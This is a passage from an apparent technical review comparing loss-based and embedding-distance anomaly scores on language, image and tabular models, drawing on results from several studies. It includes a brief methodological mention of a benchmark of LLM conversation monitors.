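A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different embeddings, and on these runs that was enough to detect anomalies. A second saved set of near-zero embeddings gave an AUROC of 98.1% on run 4. Sánchez Andreu treats this as a hypothesis about random features that needs new tests, since he has only two such sets and chose the early and late stretches of three runs to compare.

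Simple checks would have caught the error. The loading function should stop if any weight is missing, and the builder should check the lengths of a few embeddings before computing any score. Running the same detector on several randomly initialised copies of the network shows how much the pretraining contributes, and testing a few hand-made features shows whether the task needs a network.

The audit also found that the threshold did not produce the intended false-alarm rate. Sánchez Andreu had set it so that about 0.1% of the signal windows in the reference data would raise an alarm. On held-out recordings from the same healthy bearings, the network with apparently random weights raised false alarms on 0.05% of windows in run 4 but 16.6% in run 1, and the ImageNet network raised them on 2% to 4.6%. The original paper had presented these results as comparisons at the same false-alarm rate.

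## Text: comparing the scores

A language model can supply both scores for the same text, so the scores can be compared with the model and text held fixed. Neither score was better in every such comparison. Loss did better than distance with BERT models fine-tuned on normal text and with a small general-purpose language model. Distance did much better with a model that summarises news, and the two were about even with a translation model. These differences seem to depend largely on whether the loss measures the text the model reads or the text it writes.

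### BERT, unfamiliar topics and shuffled words

Mai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on normal text with three tasks: filling in masked words, predicting the next word, and matching two copies of a sentence with a contrastive loss. They used six collections, including news stories, film reviews and emails. In each collection, they treated either one label or all labels except one as normal, and used texts with the remaining labels as anomalies. In AG News, for example, business stories might be normal, and stories about sport, science and world affairs would be anomalies.

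To get a distance score from the same models, Mai and colleagues averaged the last-layer embeddings over all tokens and computed kNN distance. This score detected anomalies, but the models' losses had a higher median AUROC. They show the gap only in a chart, without giving the numbers. A better choice of layers might not have closed the gap, since averaging over all layers hardly helped Chen and colleagues detect unfamiliar news topics.

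The losses also beat several other detectors, including CVDD, which scores a text by its distance from a set of learned vectors. For topic anomalies, they did better by 11.6% on average. They still did better on average when 5% to 15% of the training texts were anomalies, and the contrastive loss seemed the most robust to this.

Stories on different topics use different words, so word counts alone can partly distinguish them. Mai and colleagues therefore made a second kind of anomaly by shuffling the words of normal texts. For example, "voip gaining ground despite cost concerns" became "concerns voip despite cost ground gaining". Both versions have the same words and the same length, so a detector that only counts words can't tell them apart.

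They also shuffled texts in blocks of two, three or four words, which is harder to detect because most neighbouring words stay together. For example, a text of twelve words has three blocks of four, and the only two ways to move every block out of its place both keep ten of the eleven neighbouring pairs intact. From single-word to four-word shuffles, the average AUROC fell by only 4% for next-word loss, but by 11% for masked-word loss.

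Mai and colleagues attribute the difference to next-word loss scoring every token. In the twelve-word example, this always includes the one word that follows the wrong neighbour, while masking 15% of the words usually leaves that word visible. Fine-tuning on shuffled text improved detection with every loss except the contrastive loss, which they attribute to that loss comparing whole sentences. These results only rank the losses against one another, because the comparison with kNN distance covers only topic anomalies.

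To explain why different tasks suit different anomalies, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of normal and anomalous test texts. For topic anomalies, the models whose embeddings were easiest to separate also tended to be the best detectors. There was no such relationship for shuffled text.

For shuffled text, they propose that narrow feature directions matter instead. A direction is narrow if normal embeddings hardly vary along it, so a small change to a text can move its embedding outside the normal range. Suppose normal embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, and shuffling a text moves its embedding by 0.1 in the narrow direction. That is ten standard deviations, but it adds only 0.01 to a squared Euclidean distance of about 200, so kNN distance would miss it. The squared Mahalanobis distance would rise from about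 101 to 201, which is easy to detect because its standard deviation among normal texts is only about 14.

The measure of narrowness was the average gradient length on normal training data, divided by the data's total variance. Models with higher values detected shuffled text better. Next-word models tended to have the highest values and contrastive models the lowest, so the correlation may simply reflect the training task. It doesn't show that making a model's features narrower would improve detection.

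### A summariser and other publishers' news

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared the scores on a model that writes text in response to its input. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarising model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. The near anomalies were articles from other publishers, and the far anomalies were Reddit stories and chat dialogues.

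The loss score was the perplexity of the model's own summary. For the distance scores, they averaged token embeddings over either the article (input) or the summary (output). They fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to those of the articles' human-written summaries. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of their five sets of anomalies.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
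|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| kNN distance, output | 86.0 | 79.1 | 94.8 | 96.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| kNN distance, input | 88.7 | 74.3 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

An AUROC of 42.4% means the model was usually more confident when summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles than BBC ones. Averaging the perplexity of ten outputs, each written with different random parts of the network switched off, raised the AUROC only to 49.7%. The Mahalanobis distance of the output detected the same articles with an AUROC of 94.4%.

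One common failure helps to explain the difference. When given CNN articles, the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. A stock sentence like this can have a low perplexity whatever the article is about, but its embedding should be far from those of human-written summaries because it doesn't resemble them.

Not every unfamiliar article leads to a bad summary, though. Human raters gave the model's summaries an average of 3.5 out of 5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues, so the model's confidence about CNN/Daily Mail was partly justified. Perplexity failed to detect that the CNN/Daily Mail articles came from another source, which is a different task from predicting summary quality. It isn't reliable for predicting quality on unfamiliar texts either. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.256 for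 BBC articles but only 0.068 for chat dialogues, which is one reason Ren and colleagues combine it with a distance score to decide when to withhold an output.

Mahalanobis distance missed much of the information in the input embeddings. Ren and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of BBC articles from those of general web pages. On CNN/Daily Mail, its AUROC was 99.7%, compared with 65.1% for Mahalanobis distance on the same averaged embeddings. The classifier learned which directions to weight by training on the web pages as stand-in anomalies.

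### The ranking reverses on other models

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the same kind of summariser and translator, and added a plain language model. The summariser was again PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC articles. The translator was trained to translate English to French on WMT15, a standard collection of translated sentences, and its anomalies were other news texts and texts on five specialised subjects. The plain language model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters and was trained to predict the next word on the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text. Its anomalies included tweets, posts from the message board 4chan, company reports and hospital notes.

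The table gives mean AUROC and FPR95 in per cent. The distances for the summariser and translator use output embeddings. Pythia generated no output, so all its scores use the input text. The last row is AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' own method.

| Score | Summariser: AUROC | Summariser: FPR95 | Translator: AUROC | Translator: FPR95 | Pythia: AUROC | Pythia: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
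| Perplexity | 63.8 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 59.3 |
| kNN distance | 88.5 | 39.0 | 74.4 | 81.1 | 65.3 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.0 | 41.5 | 71.5 | 84.3 | 67.8 | 76.1 |
| AP-OOD | 96.4 | 16.3 | 77.4 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 55.8 |

On average, kNN distance beat perplexity by almost 25 points of AUROC with the summariser, but perplexity led by 12 points with Pythia. Results also varied by type of text. On company reports, perplexity was at chance (48.3%), while kNN distance reached 59.4%. On 4chan posts, perplexity reached 65.1%, while kNN and Mahalanobis distance were both worse than chance, at 39.3% and 35.3%.

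With the translator, kNN distance has the higher AUROC, but perplexity has the lower FPR95. A builder who can tolerate 5% false alarms would therefore prefer perplexity here, though it would still miss 77% of the anomalies.

The AUROC advantage of kNN distance also comes from one set of anomalies, legal texts, on which it scored 65.0% and perplexity scored 45.1%. Without legal texts, the mean AUROC would be 76.1% for perplexity and 75.7% for kNN distance.

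### How predictable the output is

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between summarising and translating to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has many good summaries, so even a perfect summariser spreads its probability over many possible words, and its perplexity varies for reasons unrelated to how familiar the article is. A sentence has fewer good translations, so high perplexity is more likely to mean that the sentence is unfamiliar to the model.

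Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs to estimate it.

This explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. Perplexity's AUROC was 8.5 points higher with the translator than with the summariser, while kNN and Mahalanobis distance each scored more than 14 points lower. Most of the change in ranking therefore came from the distance methods doing worse, which the predictability of the output doesn't explain. The translator's anomalies were probably harder to detect, since Ren and colleagues note that the translation data sets differ less from one another because their texts are single sentences.

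Entropy, another measure of the model's uncertainty about its output, did better for the summariser than for the translator, with mean AUROCs of 79.3% and 69.1%. If summarising were simply too unpredictable for scores based on the model's predictions, entropy should have done worse there too.

Ren and colleagues' own results are a further problem. On the four sets of articles in the table above, their summariser's perplexity had a mean AUROC of 71.2%. On the eight translation sets that both studies used, their translator's perplexity had a mean AUROC of only 45.9%, even though translations should be more predictable than summaries.

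### Reading a text or writing one

Pythia's perplexity measures the input text, while the summariser's and translator's perplexity measures only the model's confidence in its own output. The loss in Mai and colleagues' tests also measured the input, and it beat kNN distance. Across these tests, the loss beat ordinary distance scores on average when it measured the input. When it measured the output, it did clearly worse than those scores for the summariser and about as well for the translator.

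*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides separate evidence that input perplexity reflects familiarity. It found that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, an open language model, was highly correlated with how often their word sequences occur in Dolma, OLMo's training collection. This check was possible because Dolma is public, unlike the training data of most large language models.

Input perplexity still depends on the text's entropy as well as the model's familiarity with it. Company reports contain a lot of standard wording, which may be why Pythia's perplexity didn't separate them from the varied text of the Pile.

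These tests also don't isolate the effect of reading versus writing, because Pythia and the summariser were tested with different normal data and different anomalies. The Pile is far more varied than a collection of BBC articles, so the 100,000 normal texts that Hofmann and colleagues used to fit each distance score may cover BBC news well but the Pile poorly. Pythia's loss depends on everything it learned in training. A cleaner test would train a plain language model on the BBC articles and compare its loss on new articles with the summariser's perplexity and embedding distances.

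Scores on the output also take longer to compute. For a batch of 32 texts, Hofmann and colleagues measured 28 milliseconds to embed the inputs with PEGASUS and about 35 seconds to generate the outputs. An input distance can flag an article before the model generates the text that output perplexity and output distance require.

### How much averaging hides

Perhaps distance scored worse than perplexity on Pythia only because averaging the token embeddings hid the anomalies, as in the two-token example. AP-OOD's results partly support this. By learning its own weighted averages, it raised Pythia's mean AUROC to 86.7%, above perplexity's 77.6%. Pythia's embeddings therefore contained information that the ordinary distances missed, and perplexity's advantage depended on how those distances combined the tokens.

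A test on the summariser's input embeddings isolates the effect more directly. AP-OOD has a setting, β, that controls how strongly it favours particular tokens. Changing β from 0, which weights all tokens equally, to 0.25 raised mean AUROC from 84.1% to 99.0% and lowered FPR95 from 58.6% to 4.0%. Other values of β up to 2 also beat equal weighting, but by less.

However, averaging can't explain the reversal by itself, because the distances that beat perplexity on the summariser also used averaged embeddings. Ren and colleagues' linear classifier reached an AUROC of 99.7% on CNN/Daily Mail using averaged embeddings, so the average still contained the difference between publishers, but an ordinary distance didn't give it enough weight.

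Perplexity is also an average. Veličković and colleagues found that one wrong token hardly changes the perplexity of a long string, and they note that most of their results on perplexity come from averaging rather than from the logarithmic loss itself. They observed the same trends in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, although less cleanly than in a small model trained only to copy. A fair comparison with AP-OOD should therefore also try other ways of combining token losses, such as averaging only the highest few per cent.

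AP-OOD's advantage also depended partly on having stand-in anomalies. Hofmann and colleagues didn't train it on anomalies in these tests, but they chose its settings by how well it detected texts from a separate general collection. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance has no such settings. Someone without a suitable collection might choose worse settings for AP-OOD. With β = 1/√D, for instance, where D is the embedding size, the mean AUROC on the summariser's output was 81.1%, lower than the 84.7% with equal weights.

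### Two translators that disagree

Ren et al. and Hofmann et al. each trained a standard-size transformer on WMT15 and tested it on the same eight sets of anomalies. Their Mahalanobis results are broadly similar, but their perplexity results are very different. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with Mahalanobis distance computed on output embeddings.

| Anomalies | Perplexity: Ren | Perplexity: Hofmann | Mahalanobis: Ren | Mahalanobis: Hofmann |
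|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 60.9 | 49.7 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 49.6 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 49.4 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Law | 39.2 | 45.1 | 48.2 | 64.2 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Koran | 65.7 | 71.8 | 83.8 | 75.6 |
| IT | 34.3 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Subtitles | 35.9 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Mean | 45.9 | 72.3 | 75.3 | 71.5 |

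For IT texts, perplexity does worse than chance in Ren and colleagues' study but is an excellent detector in Hofmann and colleagues' study. A reversed sign can't explain the difference. Reversing Ren and colleagues' score would raise the AUROC for IT texts only to 65.7%, and it would lower the AUROC for the Koran from 65.7% to 34.3%, further from Hofmann and colleagues' result.

Ren and colleagues trained their translator for 2 million steps, and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, both with a stated batch size of 1,024. The longer training may have made Ren and colleagues' translator more confident on unfamiliar sentences as well as familiar ones. In their study, translations of IT texts and subtitles scored worse on an automatic measure than translations of normal sentences, yet usually had lower perplexity.

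Decoding, the procedure for choosing the output words, may also matter. Ren and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and extends the most promising ones. They kept ten candidates and adjusted their scores for length. Keeping more candidates tends to produce outputs with a higher probability under the model, and the effect on perplexity could differ between normal and unfamiliar inputs.

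These details don't establish the cause. Scoring one translator at several points in its training and with several decoding methods could show how much each factor contributes. Until someone does this, neither set of perplexity results reliably predicts how another translator will behave.

Legal texts are hard to detect in both studies, and they may not be anomalies at all. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occur in the training data, the highest share of any test set. Their translation model also did better on legal texts than on held-out normal sentences, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) of 53.8 against 41.8. A detector that accepts legal texts as normal may therefore be correct, even though the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

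The summariser results show a similar disagreement, but about distance. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of about 42% in both studies. Mahalanobis distance on the output had an AUROC of 94.4% in the study by Ren and colleagues but 62.7% in the one by Hofmann and colleagues. For kNN distance on the input, the figures were 88.7% and 54.3%.

A difference in the choice of normal outputs could affect the output scores. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe running the model on normal articles to get the output embeddings. If the model's faults also occur on some BBC articles, a Gaussian fitted to its own outputs would score those faults as more normal. This can't explain the gap on the input, which doesn't involve summaries.

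On CNN/Daily Mail, Ren and colleagues found that kNN distance was better on the input and Mahalanobis distance was better on the output, while Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse. The differences were much smaller for far anomalies. On chat dialogues, both distances had an AUROC above 95% in both studies, whether computed on the input or the output.

### Larger models and whole conversations

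It is also less clear what counts as normal for larger language models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these models' training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to find texts clearly outside them. Training also has several phases, such as general pretraining followed by instruction-following, each with its own data.

A builder can avoid this problem by choosing the normal data directly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does this for conversations with language models. Its distance score is the Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation's last-layer activations from those of safe conversations. Its loss score is the mean perplexity per token, used to look for anomalous prompts and responses. The benchmark also tests ensembles of guard models, on the idea that their outputs will differ on unfamiliar conversations.

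The mean loss on a whole conversation covers both the user's question and the reply, so a long reply can hide an unusual question. Suppose a question has 20 tokens and the reply has 380, with a mean loss of 0.5 nats per token in the reply. An ordinary question with a mean loss of 2 nats per token gives a conversation mean of 0.575. A very unusual question with a mean loss of 4 nats raises it only to 0.675. Scoring the question and the reply separately would keep the full difference of 2 nats.

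Averaging embeddings over the whole conversation would dilute the question in the same way. The last token's embedding would avoid the averaging, but after a long reply it may contain little about how the question was worded. An embedding taken at the end of the question would better match a loss computed on the question alone.

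## Images and tables: comparing the scores

When researchers use the same network to score images or table rows by both training loss and embedding distance, distance usually detects anomalies better. Its advantage ranges from almost nothing to 26 points of AUROC, and in some settings loss does better. For tables, a simpler option is to measure the distance between raw rows, without a network.

### One rotation classifier, two scores

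Sohn and colleagues trained a network on one class of pictures to recognise how many quarter turns they had given each picture. One score was the classifier's confidence in the correct rotation, which is closely related to its loss. For the other, they took the embeddings just below the classifier's output and applied kernel density estimation (KDE):

KDE(z) = (1/γ) log Σᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²).

The sum runs over the stored normal embeddings zᵢ, and γ sets how quickly their contribution falls with distance. A low score indicates an anomaly. If γ is large, the nearest stored embedding dominates the sum, and the score is roughly minus the squared distance to it. KDE is therefore a distance score that uses all the neighbours.

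The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column applies KDE to a network with random weights.

| Normal data | Rotation classifier's confidence | KDE, same network | KDE, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 60.5 |
| One of 20 groups in CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.9 | 58.7 |
| One class of Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 94.6 | 89.4 |
| Cats or dogs | 86.1 | 86.4 | 50.8 |
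| Faces without glasses | 51.4 | 77.4 | 57.3 |

KDE did better in all 40 classes that make up the first three rows, by 0.3 to 15.7 points. On Fashion-MNIST, even KDE on a random network did better than the trained classifier's confidence.

The gap was also wide for industrial defects. MVTec contains photographs of objects and materials in 15 categories, each with about 241 defect-free training pictures. Sohn and colleagues trained on small patches and gave each picture the score of its most anomalous patch. The classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 71.0% for finding defective pictures and 75.6% for locating the defect. KDE on the same networks' embeddings reached 83.5% and 92.6%.

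### The case against the classifier's confidence

Sohn and colleagues argue that the rotation classifier solves the wrong problem, because it learns a boundary between upright pictures and rotated ones, which act as simulated anomalies. Its confidence is a good anomaly score only if real anomalies fall on the rotated side of that boundary. Faces with glasses probably don't, because they are as easy to orient as faces without them, which would explain an AUROC close to chance.

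The method also assumes that normal pictures are all upright. When Sohn and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 pictures at random before training, AUROC fell to 60.7%. They computed this figure from the embeddings, so it is evidence against rotation prediction as a training task and not only against the classifier's confidence as a score.

They also made heat maps showing which parts of a picture most affected each score. In pictures of cats and dogs, the classifier's confidence sometimes depended on a person's face in the background, while a density score on contrastive embeddings mostly depended on the animal. These are selected examples, but they suggest that an AUROC of 86.1% can partly come from irrelevant features.

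Another advantage of distance is that the builder can choose which layer's embeddings to compare. A loss always comes from the network's output, the part most specialised for the training task. Sohn and colleagues added a projection head between the embedding and the classifier, which moved the embedding further from the task. The mean AUROC of KDE over the five collections, weighted by their number of classes, rose from 86.6% to 88.2%, but AUROC on faces fell from 77.4% to 69.5%.

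A better score computed from the classifier's outputs might close much of the gap. Golan and El-Yaniv's original detector, with 72 transformations and a Dirichlet fit, reached 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST, about a point below KDE on the rotation network, and 88.8% on cats and dogs, 2.4 points above it. The networks differ, so this isn't a clean test. But the Dirichlet step made a large difference on Fashion-MNIST in Bergman and Hoshen's rerun, which also suggests that the details of the score matter there.

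Sohn and colleagues also used labelled anomalies to tune their method. They chose the learning rate, the depth of the projection head and several other settings using 500 normal and 500 anomalous CIFAR-10 images, then kept those settings for the other datasets.

### When a better contrastive loss makes distance worse

Sohn and colleagues report both kinds of score only for the rotation task. For the other tasks, they report only detectors fitted to the embeddings. One of these, KDE, had a mean AUROC of 80.4% after training on denoising and 86.8% after contrastive training.

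When all the training pictures belong to one class, contrastive training conflicts with distance scoring. The loss falls as the network pushes different pictures apart, but a distance score works only if normal pictures stay together. With many negatives, the loss is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere. Every anomaly then lies close to a normal embedding, so distance can't detect it.

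Sohn and colleagues found this effect in the output of the projection head. Detection got worse as the embeddings covered the sphere more evenly, with a correlation of 0.914 between unevenness and AUROC. Larger batches, which supply more negatives, made the spread more even. With large batches, detection from the head's output was only slightly better than chance. The network learned too little from very small batches, and a batch of 32 pictures worked best.

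To fix this, they add rotated copies of the training pictures and treat them as separate pictures. The embeddings of all four orientations together can then cover the sphere, while the upright ones occupy only part of it. This raised the mean AUROC from 86.8% to 89.8%. Unlike rotation prediction, this method doesn't require the normal pictures to share an orientation. With randomly rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, AUROC was still 92.4%.

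### Masked autoencoders and neighbours of the same colour

Reiss and colleagues tried both scores on a pretrained masked autoencoder. They report that reconstruction error "works badly" but give no figure for it. The kNN distance between the autoencoder's embeddings was better than reconstruction error, but much worse than the same distance between DINO's embeddings. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

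| Pictures | kNN, masked autoencoder | kNN, DINO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 97.1 |
| Bird species | 73.1 | 93.9 |
| Ten kinds of animal | 83.2 | 99.3 |

Reiss and colleagues chose the ten kinds of animal to make the test easy, since the animals are quite different from one another and their pictures resemble the photographs in ImageNet. The masked autoencoder still trailed by 16 points.

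A masked autoencoder's training loss helps to explain why its nearest neighbours share colours rather than content. The model has to predict the pixel values of hidden patches, so every error in brightness or colour, anywhere in a patch, adds to the loss. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the encoder fails to preserve the overall brightness and the prediction is off by 0.2 everywhere, the mean squared error is 0.04. If it gets the brightness right but misses an animal's ear, which covers 5% of the patch and differs from its surroundings by 0.5, the error is only 0.0125. Preserving the brightness therefore reduces the loss about three times as much as preserving the ear, although the ear is more useful for identifying the animal.

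The loss doesn't determine how the encoder arranges this information, so a network could in principle store colour in a few directions with little effect on distance. The neighbours that Reiss and colleagues found suggest that colour has a larger effect in practice. Contrastive training usually makes distance depend less on colour. It often changes a picture's colours and crop to make the two copies, which are harder to match if the embedding depends heavily on colour.

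Masked autoencoders still do very well on ordinary classification when researchers fine-tune them with labels, but less well when a linear classifier uses their embeddings unchanged. Reiss and colleagues see this as the same weakness that appears in anomaly detection, because labels can bring out information about content during fine-tuning and anomaly detection has no labels. Embeddings that place images of the same colour close together might still suit a detector for wrongly dyed fabrics.

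A network can reconstruct anomalies well without copying its input. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on some of the handwritten digits with a code of only two numbers, which is far too small to copy a picture. They decoded points from all over the code space and passed the resulting pictures through the network again. The loss was very low in a small area where the regions of two digits met. A picture from such an area can look like neither digit and still have a low reconstruction error.

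### Tables, where raw columns beat both scores

The clearest comparison on tabular data also comes from Reiss and colleagues. They trained GOAD and ICL (described in the section on loss scores) on 31 data sets from the ODDS collection. They scored each row by the method's own training task, by kNN distance (k = 5) on the learned features after discarding the final classifier, and by the same distance on the raw columns. The table gives means in per cent.

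| Score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAD, own task | 78.2 | 54.4 |
| GOAD, kNN on its features | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| ICL, own task | 88.9 | 68.1 |
| ICL, kNN on its features | 89.4 | 69.8 |
| kNN on the raw columns | 90.2 | 69.9 |

Distance clearly beat GOAD's own score, but for ICL the two scores performed within half a point of each other, a gap that could easily depend on the choice of data sets. GOAD's low figure may partly reflect its settings. Reiss and colleagues tried to select the best available configuration, but Thimonier and colleagues found that GOAD's performance can depend heavily on its architecture.

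More surprisingly, neither network improved on the raw columns. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) still describes kNN distance as one of the strongest detectors on clean tables, so this finding largely holds. Reiss and colleagues mention a similar case with 3D scans of industrial parts, where hand-made descriptions of surface shape beat learned ones.

### Nine pretext tasks on 26 tables

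In 2023, Mai and colleagues tried to explain why learned embeddings fail to help on tables. They pointed out that the earlier comparison had used only one value of k, and that GOAD and ICL had different architectures. Their study covered 26 data sets from ODDS (their table lists 27), with 129 to 567,469 rows and 3 to 400 columns. They took half of the normal rows for training, set aside a fifth of that half for validation, and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies.

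They used nine pretext tasks:

- predicting which rotation they had applied to a row, treated as a point in space
- predicting which of several fixed reorderings of the columns they had applied
- predicting which fixed set of columns they had replaced with values from another row
- marking each replaced column separately
- restoring the original row after such replacements, as a denoising autoencoder does
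- matching two copies of a row altered by rotation, by reordering or by replacement, which makes three contrastive tasks
- matching part of a row to the rest, as in ICL.

Mai and colleagues used residual networks and transformers designed for tables, with embeddings of 128 or 192 numbers. Within each configuration, they kept the model with the lowest loss on normal validation data, then fitted five simple detectors, including kNN distance, to the embeddings.

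They did not test loss scores. To compare the embeddings, they excluded end-to-end detectors and adapted GOAD and ICL. Their results therefore explain why distance on a learned embedding can do worse than distance on raw columns, but don't show whether loss would have done better.

No pretext task beat kNN distance on the raw columns, even though the comparison used the best-performing architecture and training loss for each task. The classification tasks generally did better than contrastive training and reconstruction. The outcome was the same with other detectors.

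### Attacks that kNN distance lost

An embedding can worsen results on an easy task, as it did on the HTTP data set. The data set contains 567,469 network connections, of which 2,211 are attacks, and describes each with only three columns. On these columns the detectors had AUROCs between 87.9% and 100%, with a median of 99.7%.

Mai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict rotations, then used it to turn the three columns into an embedding of 192 numbers. On this embedding, the AUROC of kNN distance fell to 71.8%, while three other detectors and a linear classifier trained with labelled attacks stayed at about 99%. The embedding therefore still separated the attacks from normal traffic, but kNN distance no longer detected them well.

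Mai and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant directions, which swamp a Euclidean distance as noise does. The result for isolation forest, one of the successful detectors, supports this explanation. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on a randomly chosen coordinate and counts the splits needed to isolate an input. Irrelevant coordinates weaken it too, because it splits less often on those that separate the attacks from normal data, but its AUROC of about 99% indicates that the embedding still has some coordinates that do so.

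The account is less convincing for the one-class support vector machine, which also stayed at about 99% but uses the same Euclidean distances as kNN. One difference is that it weighs distances to many stored rows, whereas kNN uses only the closest few. With more than 200,000 normal rows in training, a few odd ones close to the attacks could give every attack near neighbours and so lower kNN's score. Inspecting those neighbours would test this explanation.

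### Ruling out a mixture of normal rows and anomalies

To test whether the embeddings of most data sets mixed the anomalies with the normal rows, Mai and colleagues trained linear classifiers with labels, once on the raw columns and once on the embeddings. Most data sets were almost perfectly separable in their raw form, and accuracy on the embeddings was on average about the same for every task except the one based on ICL. The anomalies were therefore still separable, which rules out mixing as the general explanation. The test is less informative for the four data sets with at most ten anomalies, because a classifier has very few examples to learn from.

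The next experiment removed principal components from the embeddings. These are directions ordered by how much the normal data vary along them. Dropping the 10% with the most variation improved all the detectors and gave most of the possible gain. Performance then stayed roughly stable until 90% were gone. Normal rows hardly vary in the remaining directions, so even a small deviation there stands out.

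The best of the five detectors on the full embeddings applies the same principle by measuring the length of the part of an embedding that lies outside the main principal components. This is essentially the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder fitted to the embeddings. In the five-point example, this kind of score catches B = (0.5, −0.5) and misses A = (6, 6). Distance is usually the better score for a network's embeddings, but on these tables reconstruction error in the embedding space did better than kNN distance in the same space. It still did worse than kNN on the raw columns.

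Small artificial examples gave similar results. Mai and colleagues made nine data sets of points in a plane and trained a network on each to recognise a rotation. Two numbers already described each point completely, so the network's 128-number embedding could only rearrange the same information. Detection usually got worse with the embedding, and improved again after they discarded the half of its directions with the most variation.

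They conclude that learned embeddings help when the input contains a lot of irrelevant information, as pixels do, and add little when someone has already chosen informative columns. Their evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, about half of the raw columns were enough for performance to plateau, which suggests that many ODDS columns are irrelevant too. But when they added uninformative columns, the performance of kNN distance dropped more than that of any other detector. Its success on ODDS therefore probably depends on how few uninformative columns those tables contain.

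### Anomalies that favour a learned embedding

ODDS contains a mix of anomaly types, so Mai and colleagues also replaced its anomalies with four artificial types. Their charts show the results without exact figures, but the ranking of the methods is clear.

| Artificial anomaly | How they made it | Better than the raw columns |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Fit clusters to normal rows, then double the covariance within each cluster | Contrastive embeddings |
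| Cluster | Double the distance of each cluster's mean from zero | Contrastive embeddings |
| Global | Draw each column independently and uniformly | None |
| Dependency | Break the usual relations between columns | Rotation and replaced-column classification |

The pretext tasks' ranking on global anomalies was the closest to their ranking on the real ODDS anomalies, so ODDS may contain mostly anomalies that favour raw columns. Dependency anomalies resemble B in the five-point example, where each coordinate is ordinary and only the combination is wrong. Contrastive embeddings did worst on these, though they did best on local and cluster anomalies. A builder who expects invoices with ordinary amounts but impossible combinations of tax and price has more reason to try a learned embedding than the ODDS average suggests.

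### When reconstruction error wins

Two studies from 2026 compare both scores on the same autoencoder. Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, used network connections with 41 features, from the same original competition data as HTTP. They trained a variational autoencoder on normal connections only. Its encoder gives a mean and a variance for each of eight code numbers and draws the code at random from that distribution. The training loss is

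reconstruction error + β × KL(code distribution ‖ standard Gaussian).

A larger β pulls the codes of all inputs towards the same distribution. The loss score used only the reconstruction error, and the distance score was the mean distance to the k nearest training codes. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| β | Reconstruction error | kNN, k = 1 | kNN, k = 100 | kNN, k = 5,000 |
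|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| 0.00001 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
| 0.01 | 96.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| 0.1 | 96.5 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| 0.5 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 91.7 |

Distance gives the best single result, with a small β and a very large k. But reconstruction error does better at every β when k = 1, and at every k when β is 0.1 or more.

The random codes may explain much of the decline. Suppose two inputs have code means of 0 and 1. If the encoder's standard deviation is 0.05, their sampled codes differ by 1 on average, with noise of about 0.07. If a large β has pushed the standard deviation up to 1, the noise is about 1.4, which is larger than the average difference. Using the means instead of random draws would remove this noise, although a large β would still pull the means together.

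Finding the best β and k requires labelled attacks. Over all the settings that Baptiste and colleagues tried, the AUROC varied by less than a point for reconstruction error but ranged from 75.1% to 97.9% for distance. Without labels, reconstruction error would have been the safer choice on this table, although its AUROC was one or two points below the best distance score. Baptiste and colleagues also found normal connections that only one of the two scores classified correctly, so combining the scores might help.

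### Noise in the spectra of planets

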